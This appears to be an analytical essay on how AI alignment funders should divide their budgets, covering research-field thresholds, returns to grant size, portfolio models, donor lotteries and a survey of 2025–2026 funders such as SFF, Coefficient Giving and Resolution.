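Even an excellent group may achieve little if nobody else works on its subject. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied how isolated groups turn into a field. They mapped the networks of co-authors in nine subjects, from string theory to influenza research.

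At first such a network consists of separate clusters. As the field grows, each member tends to have more links. In string theory, for example, the average number of links per author grew roughly as the number of authors to the power 0.36, so ten times as many authors meant a little more than twice as many links each. The clusters eventually join, usually early in a field's history, into one large network that contains most of the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser compare this to a liquid boiling, because a small change transforms the whole system.

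The number of authors at that point varied enormously.

| Field | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

The largest figure is about 350 times the smallest, so no single headcount is the threshold for every field. The number of links per author varied much less, from about 1.7 to 4. Near the joining point, the networks looked like chains of tight clusters, with only a few people connecting each cluster to the next. This suggests that a few collaborations can matter a great deal, and that a funder building a new agenda might get more from paying two existing groups to work together than from starting a third. But joint papers may only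 be a sign that people already share questions and methods, in which case paying for collaboration would produce joint papers without creating a field.

Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) asked whether a region needs a minimum number of scientists before it can establish itself in a field. Their study from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance*, used publication records to follow semiconductor, embryonic stem cell and internet researchers into regions about the size of an American state. The semiconductor data alone covered two million researchers and 1,633 regions.

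Servedio and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to move to places that already had others in their field, or to begin their careers there. In semiconductors, the number of newcomers a region attracted was proportional to the number of researchers already there raised to the power 0.79, so a region with ten times as many researchers attracted about six times as many newcomers. The curve, fitted to regions with between 1 and 60 researchers, was smooth, without the jump or steepening that a critical mass should have produced.

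Regions that entered a field early usually stayed ahead. The main exceptions were China's regions, which entered semiconductor research late but grew so fast that by 2007 more scientists had taken up work there than in California. Servedio and colleagues tentatively attribute this growth to decades of deliberate effort, including large budgets and the recruitment of scientists trained abroad.

The two studies can both be right, because networks of authors can join up suddenly while the number of scientists in each region grows smoothly. The study by Servedio and colleagues weakens one argument for large grants, that a new centre must start big or it will never attract anyone. Two or three alignment researchers in a new city can attract a fourth, though more slowly than an established centre like Berkeley or London would. Neither study measured results, and Servedio and colleagues deliberately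 ignored the quality of the papers, so neither shows whether those first few researchers can produce anything.

### Larger grants and results per dollar

Studies of grants come closer to a funder's decision. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared how much money each researcher had received from the council with four measures taken over a four-year period: the number of papers, the citations to those papers, the citations to the most cited paper, and the number of highly cited papers.

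Fortin and Currie reason that a few large grants can have more impact than many small ones only if impact rises faster than grant size. They found that researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but the relation was weak, and each additional dollar generally added less impact than the one before. Researchers who also had money from Canada's health research agency were no more productive than those without it.

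Other studies of grants had similar results. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, used a measure closer to originality. For Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences since 1991, they counted how often researchers published on emerging topics, identified by keywords, before and after each award. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords, but Ohniwa and colleagues treat the best investment for the funder as a separate question. A grant four times as large has to produce four times as many new topics to match the smaller one per yen.

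Even if impact per dollar falls with grant size, these comparisons may overstate what the extra money achieves. Funding agencies usually try to give more to stronger researchers, who would probably have published more anyway. Other biases could make large grants look less effective than they are. A researcher may need a large grant because the subject is expensive, and an ecologist who needs only a notebook can publish more papers per dollar than one who needs a research ship.

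The case for large grants is strongest when a project needs something that cannot be divided. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples, and the same reasoning applies to alignment experiments that need a secure computing environment or a large training run. The paper adds that small groups often fail to reach the critical mass they need to transform a subject, but the evidence for critical mass is much weaker.

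### The costs that university grants leave out

The researchers in the Canadian study already had university jobs, so their universities had covered much of the fixed cost before any grant arrived. Most alignment non-profits have no host university, and their funders pay for nearly everything.

This can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the university spends $200,000 a year on a professor's salary and laboratory, and impact rises with the square root of the grant, so quadrupling the grant doubles the impact. These numbers are invented, but they assume diminishing returns to larger grants, which Fortin and Currie found.

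| Annual grant | Impact | Impact per $100,000 of grant | Impact per $100,000 of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| $100,000 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| $200,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| $400,000 | 28.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

An agency that pays only for the grant gets the most impact per dollar from the smallest grant. A funder that also pays the $200,000 fixed cost does best with a grant of $200,000, for a total cost of $400,000. With a square-root curve, the best grant for such a funder always equals the fixed cost, because √*g*/(*C* + *g*) is largest when the grant *g* equals the fixed cost *C*.

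The grant studies also provide little evidence about people without a job or a laboratory, since everyone in the Canadian sample already had both. They measure the effect of giving more money to researchers who can already work. An alignment funder's decision often determines whether a group can work at all, and each extra dollar may make the most difference at that stage.

Most of these studies also count papers and citations. A highly cited paper may contain no method that anyone uses, and convincing evidence that an approach fails may attract few citations. The British panels came closer to judging quality, but they assessed six and a half years of work at once, far longer than most alignment grants last. The British groups also worked before AI agents could run experiments, so a group may now need fewer people than those figures suggest.

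Small grants can still be a very good use of a funder's money when someone else pays the fixed cost. In the table, $50,000 to a professor with a salary buys 10 units of impact. The best return on a project the funder must pay for entirely is 20 units for $400,000, a quarter as much per dollar. The comparison holds only if the professor wants to work on alignment and has time for it. A funder with a small budget should therefore look first for people whose universities already pay them, and ask how many hours a week they can spare from teaching and their other research.

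## Dividing a fixed budget when each agenda has a threshold

A funder that cannot find enough researchers with university salaries has to pay the fixed costs of the agendas it supports. How many agendas it should support depends on the returns curve, which is how an agenda's chance of a result changes with its spending.

If returns diminish from the first dollar, the first $100,000 does more for an agenda than the next $100,000. Money then usually does the most good where there is least of it, so the funder should spread it widely. If returns follow an S-shaped curve, the first dollars achieve almost nothing, later dollars achieve more, and after some point each extra dollar adds less again. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives the example of a video call, which is nearly useless until the connection is fast enough and gains little from any extra speed. The studies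 of university grants mostly found diminishing returns, but an agenda that has to pay its own fixed costs is more likely to have a threshold.

In *Government Expenditure on Research Plans and their Diversity*, Ishii and Nakagawa (2019) use a model with no threshold to argue for spreading money across research plans. They were responding to a Japanese policy of concentrating money on a few selected fields. In the model, the government wants research at some point on a line from 0 to 1 but does not yet know which point, and a plan is worth less the further it lies from that point. Researchers choose where to place their plans and what to charge. The plans end up evenly spaced, so four plans sit at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and the government buys as many as it can.

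This supports spreading less strongly than it seems to, because at those prices the government would do equally well to wait until it knew what it wanted. The result also changes once each plan has a fixed cost. Each plan's expected earnings are inversely proportional to the cube of the number of plans, so only a limited number can cover the cost, and an eightfold rise in the fixed cost halves that number.

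### The tangent rule

Suppose a funder has a budget *B* and wants at least one success from a set of identical agendas that succeed or fail independently. If each funded agenda gets *x*, the funder can support *B*/*x* of them. Each fails with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))^(*B*/*x*).

To maximise this, the funder has to minimise the chance that every agenda fails. The logarithm of that chance is (*B*/*x*) ln(1 − *p*(*x*)), and *B* is fixed, so the best *x* is the one that maximises

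−ln(1 − *p*(*x*))/*x*.

When *p* is small, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*, so the formula gives nearly the most efficient scale, where results per dollar are highest. As *p* grows, the best share becomes somewhat larger than that scale, because the funder here needs only one success and spreading the budget across many promising agendas wastes some money on second and third successes.

To find the ideal share for each agenda, the funder can plot −ln(1 − *p*) against spending and draw the steepest straight line from the origin that touches the curve. The ideal share is the spending at the point of contact. The line is tangent to the curve there, so the last dollar adds exactly as much as the average dollar. An agenda with less money would still gain more than the average from another dollar, and one with more money would gain less. The funder then divides the budget by the ideal share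 to get the number of agendas to fund, and tries the whole numbers on either side. If the curve bends downward from the start, the line touches it at the origin, and the funder should spread the money across as many agendas as possible.

Law, in *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, derives the same kind of rule for conservationists who move endangered animals, such as black rhinos, between isolated populations. Each animal has a cost, such as transport, that doesn't improve its chance of breeding. Law maximises total returns rather than the chance of one success, and considers several shapes of curve.

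| Returns once the set-up cost is paid | Best plan for a fixed budget |
|---|---|
| Nothing until a certain amount, then a fixed return | As many as can get that amount |
| Each dollar adds the same | One |
| Each dollar adds more than the last | One |
| Each dollar adds less than the last | The number given by the tangent rule |
| S-shaped | The number given by the tangent rule |

The first row would suit a funder who assumes that an agenda produces nothing below its minimum viable scale and reaches its full value at that scale, but research groups usually keep improving for some time after they become viable.

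Law's formulas also show how far the ideal share exceeds the fixed cost. If returns grow with the square root of spending beyond the fixed cost, the ideal total is twice the fixed cost, which matches the earlier result that the best grant equals the fixed cost. If returns grow with that extra spending raised to the power 0.8, so that doubling it raises returns by 74%, the ideal total is five times the fixed cost. A funder should therefore support fewer agendas when returns diminish more slowly.

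### Dividing $12 million

In this invented example, a funder has $12 million. An agenda has no chance of a result until it has spent a threshold amount *F*, and after that its chance is

*p*(*x*) = 0.2(1 − *e*^(−(*x* − *F*)/2)),

with *x* and *F* in millions of dollars. The chance can never exceed 20%, because the idea behind the agenda may be wrong, which money cannot change. Each $1.4 million beyond the threshold closes about half of the remaining gap to 20%. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

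| Agendas | Each gets | No threshold | *F* = $1m | *F* = $2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12m | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | $6m | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 3 | $4m | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | $3m | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| 6 | $2m | 56% | 39% | 0% |
| 12 | $1m | 63% | 0% | 0% |

Without a threshold, every further split helps. With a threshold of $1 million, four agendas are best. Twelve would achieve nothing, because each would spend its whole share getting started. The tangent rule gives an ideal share of about $2.85 million per agenda, which would fund 4.2 agendas. Four agendas give 41.8% and five give 41.2%, so the exact number matters little near the peak. With a threshold of $2 million, the ideal share rises to about $4.45 million and the best number of agendas falls to three.

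The 20% ceiling is the main reason to fund more than one agenda. If enough money could instead make success almost certain, with *p*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*kx*) for some constant *k*, then −ln(1 − *p*) would equal *kx* and dividing the budget would make no difference. If that curve also had a threshold, a single agenda would be best. A funder who thinks an agenda's main risk is a wrong idea should therefore back more agendas than one who thinks the main risk is running out of time or staff.

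### Getting the threshold wrong

Nobody knows the threshold of a real agenda exactly. A funder who believes it is $1 million when it is really $2 million supports four agendas and has a 28% chance of success, when supporting three would have given 33%. The opposite mistake, funding three when four would have been best, lowers the chance of success by only two percentage points.

When the error in the estimated threshold is larger, underestimating does more harm relative to overestimating. If the threshold is $500,000, the best plan is to fund six agendas, which gives a 49% chance. If the threshold turns out to be $2 million, none of the six reaches it and the chance is zero. A funder who plans for $2 million funds three agendas, which still have a 42% chance if the threshold is actually $500,000, seven points below the best plan.

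If the threshold is equally likely to be $1 million or $2 million, funding three agendas succeeds 36.5% of the time on average and funding four succeeds 34.9% of the time, so the funder should lean towards fewer agendas.

This is a reason to allow a margin above the estimated threshold, but it does not justify putting everything into one agenda. With a threshold of $1 million, a single agenda has a 20% chance, while even eight agendas at $1.5 million each together have a 30% chance. The single agenda does worse because it has far more money than it can use well.

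### When the whole budget is small

According to Law's analysis, a budget below the ideal share should go to one agenda. In the example with a $1 million threshold, one agenda remains the best choice for budgets up to about $4.1 million. The Transformative AI Fund expects to give about $4 million in 2026, just below that point. On this curve, it would have a 15.5% chance of a result if it funded one agenda and a 15.1% chance if it funded two. The difference is small enough that the fund could reasonably choose between one and two on other grounds, but it would have no chance of a result if it funded four agendas at $1 million each.

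A similar switch appears in trial design. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies small trials of, for example, a teaching method, where only a statistically significant result leads to a larger trial. The designer of the first trial does the most good by recruiting a mixture of people that matches the whole population if the budget is very large, but only one kind of person if it is very small.

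A small trial passes the test only if the effect stands out from random noise. When every participant costs the same, the noise depends on how many there are, not on which groups they come from, so including people from a less promising group lowers the average effect without reducing the noise. In a very large trial, noise hardly matters, and the main danger is that the result will not hold for people outside it.

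In Li and colleagues' analysis, the best group to recruit depends not only on the expected effect but also on what its members cost to recruit and how well their results predict everyone else's. Their theorem is about people in a trial and assumes that the test alone decides whether the work continues, so it is only an analogy for grants. It applies more directly within an agenda. For example, a lie-detector team with money for very few tests might do better to run them all on one kind of false statement than to try a few of every kind.

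### When agendas differ

So far every agenda has been identical, and all the funded ones have received the same amount. Equal shares are best here because each dollar beyond the threshold adds less than the one before, so moving money between two funded agendas, from the richer to the poorer, always helps. In *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022) prove a similar result for S-shaped curves whose lower and upper halves mirror each other. If there is a maximum that any option can receive, at least one best division gives each option nothing, the maximum, or one common amount in between. They were studying how to draw electoral districts, where such a curve predicts a district's chance of electing a Black representative from the share of its voters who are Black.

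Real agendas differ in their thresholds and chances of success, so the funder faces a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose which items to carry without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are agendas, the limit is the budget, and each agenda has a set-up cost.

Funding agendas in order of results per dollar until the money runs out can divide a budget badly when each agenda has a threshold. Suppose a funder has $12 million and three candidates, each of which needs its full price to have any chance of success. Agenda A costs $7 million and has a 30% chance, B costs $6 million and has a 24% chance, and C costs $6 million and has a 23% chance. A has the best chance per dollar, but funding it leaves $5 million, which is not enough for B or C. Funding B and C instead raises the chance of at least one success from 30% to 41%.

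Udell and Boyd prove that problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is seldom an obstacle in practice, and estimating the curves is much harder than doing the calculation. Their algorithm solved an auction problem with 500 goods almost exactly in about seven minutes on a desktop computer. A funder choosing among ten agendas with fixed prices has only 1,024 combinations to compare.

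In their solution to a smaller auction with 36 goods, for nearly every good the bidder either spends enough to reach the upper part of its curve or "gives up on the coordinate entirely". For a research funder, that means turning down many good applicants completely. A committee that dislikes doing so may offer each of them half of what they asked for, but on an S-shaped curve this is often the worst way to divide the money.

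Udell and Boyd also describe a shortcut in which the funder replaces the first part of each curve with the tangent line from the origin, then divides the money as if no agenda had increasing returns. With a single budget limit, the resulting error is no larger than the biggest gap between any one agenda's real curve and its straightened version, however many agendas there are. In the example with a threshold of $1 million, the straightened curve gives an agenda funded at that level about a 4% chance of a result, while the real curve gives it none. An error on one grant is trivial for a funder making a hundred, but it may affect most of the portfolio of a funder who can afford only one or two. Small funders therefore have more reason than large ones to compare whole combinations of grants.

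### Agendas that fail together

Spreading money across agendas protects a funder against one agenda's wrong assumption only if the others do not share it. Several interpretability agendas, for example, might assume that a model's internal activity contains a readable record of what the model represents as true, and they would all fail if that assumption were false.

The next table returns to the threshold of $1 million. In the middle column, every agenda depends on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the agendas succeed or fail independently. Each agenda's own chance of success is the same as before. In the last column, the agendas are fully correlated, so either all succeed or all fail.

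| Agendas | Independent | One shared assumption | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 34% | 16% |
| 4 | 42% | 34% | 13% |
| 6 | 39% | 32% | 8% |

If the agendas' outcomes are fully correlated, four agendas have a 13% chance of producing anything, the same as one agenda with $3 million. The funder has paid four fixed costs for what is effectively one attempt, and would do better to fund a single agenda properly. If the agendas share one assumption, spreading the budget still helps, but the gain over a single agenda falls from 22 percentage points to 14, and three agendas do almost as well as four.

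An unusual agenda can therefore be a better addition than a more promising one that resembles what the funder already supports. Suppose the first $6 million has gone to an agenda with an 18% chance of success. A second agenda with the same chance doesn't raise the odds that at least one succeeds if the two will always succeed or fail together. An independent agenda with half that chance raises those odds by about 7.4 percentage points. A funder can find out which case applies by asking each applicant what would have to be false for the whole agenda to fail, and comparing the answers.

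### Agendas that help each other

Agendas can also cost less if they share a fiscal sponsor, an office or research software. Suppose the first agenda has a threshold of $1 million and each further one $500,000. The best number of agendas to fund then rises from four to six, and the chance of at least one success rises from 42% to 47%. A funder who wants to support many small agendas should therefore consider paying for resources they can all use.

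One agenda's findings may also help another. In the same example with separate set-up costs, if each additional funded agenda raised the others' chances of success by a tenth of their original value, funding five agendas would be best, with a 53% chance of success. Groups working on neighbouring problems can help each other most, but they are also the most likely to share an assumption. A funder has to judge whether that help outweighs the risk that the shared assumption is wrong.

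The calculation changes more when a single success is not enough. Suppose a safeguard needs both a reliable lie detector and a way to keep the model from learning to evade it, and the two parts succeed independently. If the funder gives $6 million to one agenda for each part, the chance that both succeed is 3.4%. Splitting each $6 million between two agendas working on the same part raises this to 5.6%. Spending all $12 million on the lie detector gives a 42% chance of producing one, but the safeguard would still need somebody else to supply the other part.

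Money for such a goal has increasing returns over a wider range. With $6 million, the funder does best by funding one $3 million agenda for each part, which gives a 1.6% chance of success. Doubling the budget multiplies that chance by 3.5. A small funder should usually find out who is already paying for one part and put all its money into the other.

### How small donors can get past the threshold

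The threshold applies to an agenda's total funding from all sources. In the example, where the threshold is $1 million, a donor who gives $100,000 to a new agenda with no other funders achieves nothing. The same $100,000 given to an agenda that already has $3 million raises its chance of a result by about 0.36 percentage points. The simplest way for a small donor to have an effect is therefore to add to an agenda that others have already funded past the threshold.

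That does not help a new agenda with no large backer. If thirty donors with $100,000 each all chose the same agenda, they could fund it at $3 million and give it a 12.6% chance of a result. They could agree to pay only if pledges reached $3 million, so that nobody's money went to a group too small to be viable. They could also give the money to a fund and let its manager choose the agenda.

In both cases somebody has to find and judge the agendas, which also takes a fixed amount of time regardless of the size of the grant. If assessing a proposal properly takes 40 hours, thirty donors who each do it spend 1,200 hours between them. Most will instead spend an evening on it or follow a friend's advice.

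A donor lottery deals with both problems. Everyone pays into a pot, and a random draw, with odds proportional to what each person paid, picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. Each of the thirty donors has a 1 in 30 chance of directing $3 million, so on average each still directs $100,000. If the winner puts the pot into one new agenda, each donor's expected contribution is 12.6% divided by 30, or 0.42 percentage points. This is slightly better than adding $100,000 to an existing $3 million agenda and much better than funding a new one alone. Only the winner does the 40 hours of work.

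The first such lottery took place in January 2017. Eighteen people contributed $45,650, and the winner had given $5,050. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, backed it with his donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. In later lotteries, a wealthy backer could top up the pot to a round sum and keep the unsold tickets, so small donors had a chance at a large pot even when few people took part.

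Lotteries also have drawbacks. A group with a budget of $50,000 would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a one in ten chance of $100,000, because it can't use the larger sum well. Donors who mostly lose get less practice at judging research. Lotteries are also hard to explain to newcomers, which limits how much money they attract. Disagreement among donors matters less than it might seem, because each donor gives up control of their own money when they lose but gains control of everyone else's when they win. But a donor should stay out if others in the pool might fund something harmful and could do so more effectively with a larger sum.

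Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018 with total winnings of $4.7 million, an average of about $294,000. That would pay for the three-person group in the earlier budget for just over seven months. A typical winner could add to an existing agenda's funding or join with other funders, but could not start an agenda alone. One lottery, in January 2023, offered $2 million, which would have paid for the three-person lie-detector group for its full two years.

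Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, held its last donor lottery in January 2025. It closed the programme, along with several others, because it had spread its limited resources over too many projects. It was discussing a handover with two other organisations and offered to share its software, but no successor seems to have appeared. Donors who know each other can still run a lottery. The 2017 lottery needed little more than a donor-advised fund whose owner the other donors trusted, and a random number that a US government agency published at a time the donors had agreed in advance.

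## Many small grants or a few large ones: the arguments and current practice

A donor lottery turns many small gifts into one larger grant. Funders with more money have to decide how finely to divide it, and in 2025 and 2026 they made very different choices. Most of the figures below come from Manifund and run to 1 November 2026. SFF is the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Funder or recipient | Year | Total | Grants | Average | What a grant usually pays for |
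|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | Nearly all 2026 | $3.5m | 1,181 | $3,000 | A small project or event |
| grantmaking.ai | 2026 | $1m | 33 | $30,000 | A person or small project |
| BlueDot Impact, career transition grants | 2026 | $5.65m | 95 | $59,000 | One person moving into safety work |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | A research project, often at a university |
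| SFF | 2025 | $34.3m | 88 | $390,000 | Part of an organisation's budget |
| SFF, main round | 2026 | $63.1m | 115 | $549,000 | Part of an organisation's budget |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | 2026 | no figure | 60 | no figure | A research project, often at a university |
| Coefficient Giving, public lists | 2025 | $409m | 232 | $1.8m | Anything from a small project to a whole organisation |
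| Redwood Research | 2026 | over $70m | 1 | over $70m | Two years of a whole organisation |
| Resolution | 2026 | up to $160m | 1 | up to $160m | A whole new organisation |

BlueDot's two programmes together made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. The average was about $7,200, but few grants in either programme are likely to be near that size. Adding grantmaking.ai, Schmidt Sciences and both SFF rounds brings the total to 1,539 grants worth about $118 million. Redwood and Resolution together could receive almost twice that amount, though over several years.

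UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the UK Alignment Project's best-known figure, £27 million, as the total that governments, companies and charities have made available to the programme, which planned another round for the summer. The table gives no average for the project because this total is not the sum of its 60 awards. Dividing it by 60 gives an upper limit of £450,000 on the average award. Four Canadian projects in the programme receive much less. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) gives their awards as $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. If those are Canadian dollars, each award is worth roughly US$120,000 a year.

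The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) averages also cover a wide range of amounts. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations with a median of about $240,000. The eight largest, each over $1 million, made up a third of the total, and most of them were for policy, forecasting, biosecurity or other work outside alignment research.

### What the smaller grants can pay for

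The three-person group budgeted earlier costs $482,000 a year. An average rapid grant from BlueDot would fund it for about two days, and an average grantmaking.ai award for three weeks. The median SFF recommendation would last six months and an average Schmidt grant nine months. Only 25 of SFF's 88 recommendations would cover a full year. Only one recommendation, for a forecasting group, exceeds the $1.9 million that three researchers needed for two years in the lie-detector example.

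Many of these grants do not have to fund a whole agenda, so they can be small. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists academics who already have university posts, including Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. The programme also offers computing from the Center for AI Safety and model access from OpenAI. University faculty lead all four of the Canadian projects too, so the awards can go towards students, assistants and experiments.

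Such top-ups need only a modest success rate to be good value. A little over $10 million would pay for three of the six-person lie-detector groups, which would produce about 1.5 results on average. Schmidt's 27 projects would produce as many if one in 18 succeeded. This comparison relies on the invented lie-detector odds and assumes that every result is equally valuable.

The smallest grants, such as the $5,000 to $50,000 offered in the grantmaking.ai round, can pay for a pilot or a few months of somebody's time. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the round accepted individuals without a legal entity. BlueDot's career grants can support one person for longer, but that person still needs colleagues and a project.

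Independent groups that rely on several partial grants are the most at risk of falling below the threshold. SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus in 2025, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge, payable only as Timaeus raised money from other donors. Matching pledges made up 28% of that round. They encourage several donors to support the same group, which helps it reach the threshold, but a group can't safely hire someone with money it may never receive.

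SFF's method could also produce a total that none of its evaluators would have chosen. Each evaluator estimates the value of giving each applicant more money, in effect drawing a returns curve. Separate panels then make recommendations, and the applicant receives the sum. Timaeus's $276,000 consisted of $80,000 from one panel, $195,000 from another and about $1,000 from a simulated average evaluator. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, could adjust the final totals, so he had a chance to correct any that were too small to be useful.

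### Why Coefficient Giving makes large grants

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. The funder expects transformative AI soon and believes organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also encourages strong grantees to spend more on computing and competitive salaries.

Coefficient Giving's staff also have a practical reason to prefer large grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams. To give away $1 billion a year in grants of SFF's 2026 average size, each person would have to handle about 42 grants a year. At the average size in Coefficient Giving's 2025 lists, it would be 13. Large grants may therefore be the right policy for a funder short of staff, even if smaller ones would produce more research per dollar. A fund with $4 million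 to give doesn't have this reason to prefer large grants.

### Resolution's case for a large organisation

Several of Resolution's founders come from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, so they have now tried both approaches. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the AISI team's strategy was to build up the field, whereas Resolution will rely more on automation. Resolution's first research areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise stronger AI), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy.

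Resolution divides its grant into a $108 million base and $52 million tied to hiring and compute needs. It aims for a staff of 40 to 80 FTEs. At Forethought's planned cost of $318,000 per FTE, 80 FTEs would cost about $25 million a year, and the base alone would last more than four years. Much of the money must therefore be for compute, higher pay or later years. Resolution offers salaries well above those of most nonprofits, and plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs.

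The founders' first premise is that research areas can fill one another's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight could specify that behaviour, but its designers need to know which behaviours a model is likely to learn. Game theory might show that a debate between two AI systems has a safe outcome, while learning theory might show that ordinary training never reaches it.

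The value of spreading grants across several areas depends on how often partial successes can be combined. Suppose each of five areas has a 10% chance of solving the problem alone and a 30% chance of a partial success. If no partial successes can be combined, the chance of a solution is 41%. If one pair in ten can be combined into a solution, the chance rises to 47%, and if every pair can, it rises to 73%. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth, and most of the founders' examples are combinations they hope to find.

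Research areas can also combine when the researchers work for different organisations. The founders' main example is their own experience of AISI and Timaeus working together, which began while they were separate organisations. Resolution's agent foundations team plans to build on *Condensation*, which Sam Eisenstat wrote outside Resolution. Research on emergent misalignment spread to many organisations within a year.

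The founders answer that such exchanges are too slow. If organisations share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get six rounds, whereas weekly conversations would give them more than 150. Irving saw the benefit of fast exchange at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who had not seen the context. She found a flaw in the rules, fixed it, ran more debates and found another, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error. Theorists could then describe this problem mathematically, and it remains unsolved.

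Six months is a reasonable guess for groups that learn about one another's work from finished papers. Groups that share an office or publish working notes can be much faster. Resolution also plans to be spread out, with a large office in Berkeley and remote staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A researcher in Melbourne may talk more often to a nearby university than to some Resolution colleagues. But a common employer can tell two teams to spend a month on a shared problem, while separate organisations would have to negotiate it.

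Sharing security and engineering is a stronger reason for scale. If developers keep their best models from the public for long periods, outsiders may need expensive security to use them, and it would cost about as much for one agenda as for six. Several small organisations could share a secure facility, and Resolution hopes to let others use its automation tools. But its founders are unsure how this would work with access to unreleased models. A developer may trust one organisation but refuse to admit a dozen partners. And because Resolution's agendas share security, they could all lose access at once after a serious breach.

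The last premise is that automated research needs a lot of money. Resolution originally sought $100 million to $150 million, and is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that running many investigations in parallel works. It expects automation to suit theory especially well because checking a proof gives a model a clear signal of success. A large organisation can also pay engineers to build tools for all its research areas.

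Yet Anthropic's successful search for weak-to-strong methods cost about $18,000, so a group doesn't need $100 million to begin. Irving himself expects strongly diminishing returns to spending on tokens and processors. He gives this as a reason for Resolution to keep funding several areas even if one pulls ahead, but it is also a reason to give some compute to other organisations. The case for a very large sum therefore depends on the shared tools making every area much more productive. Those tools could also spread the same mistake to every area. Resolution plans to have models check their work against a model from another family, which should catch some of these mistakes.

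### One employer, one leadership and one funder

People who join Resolution might otherwise have led their own organisations. This is a real loss because experienced founders are scarce, and high pay makes joining more attractive. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises the same concern about global health, where money in the largest organisations may draw staff away from smaller ones and keep them from returning. Still, someone who would have been a mediocre director may do better research without running an organisation. The loss is greatest when Resolution hires someone with an unusual agenda and the ability to lead it.

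Resolution's response is a federated structure in which a handful of research directors will have considerable freedom over research direction, hiring and team culture, and will all report to Irving. The founders hope this will preserve the focus, strong leadership and easy coordination that help small teams succeed. But a director's freedom also depends on the budget. If management can cut a division's compute at short notice, it could end up in the position of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

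Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would not move everything to one favoured agenda, even if time seemed very short. He cited diminishing returns, and he expects people will still disagree about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model. He also wants staff to know that Resolution won't suddenly take away their resources. These are good intentions, and Irving would be the one making the decision, but outsiders can't enforce them.

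It is harder to keep researchers' views from converging. Resolution's founders stayed out of the AI companies partly to avoid the narrowing of views they see there, and they admit the same could happen to them. Irving's favourite combination is scalable oversight, personas and learning dynamics, but he says others at Resolution should hold different views and he wants to hear about areas the founders have missed.

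Even a varied set of agendas can share an assumption. Because so little has been tried, Irving hopes that the mathematics needed for alignment may be shallow enough for strong researchers to make rapid progress. If alignment instead requires decades of deep theory, many of Resolution's areas could fail together.

The founders also plan to support work outside Resolution. The $108 million base includes a small budget for regranting to other researchers and to infrastructure the field shares, and the founders have promised to recommend smaller organisations to funders. This returns some money to the rest of the field, but people whom Resolution turned down would have reason to hesitate before relying on it for a grant.

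Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The grant went from first conversation to confirmation in six weeks, which suits an urgent project but may mean that very few people examined the decision. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026), the philanthropic adviser Jack Lewars argues that a dominant funder's blind spots become everyone's. He has heard organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, and suggests asking whether any other funder could take over if the main one left. Replacing Resolution's base grant would take about 1.7 times the total SFF recommended in its 2026 main round.

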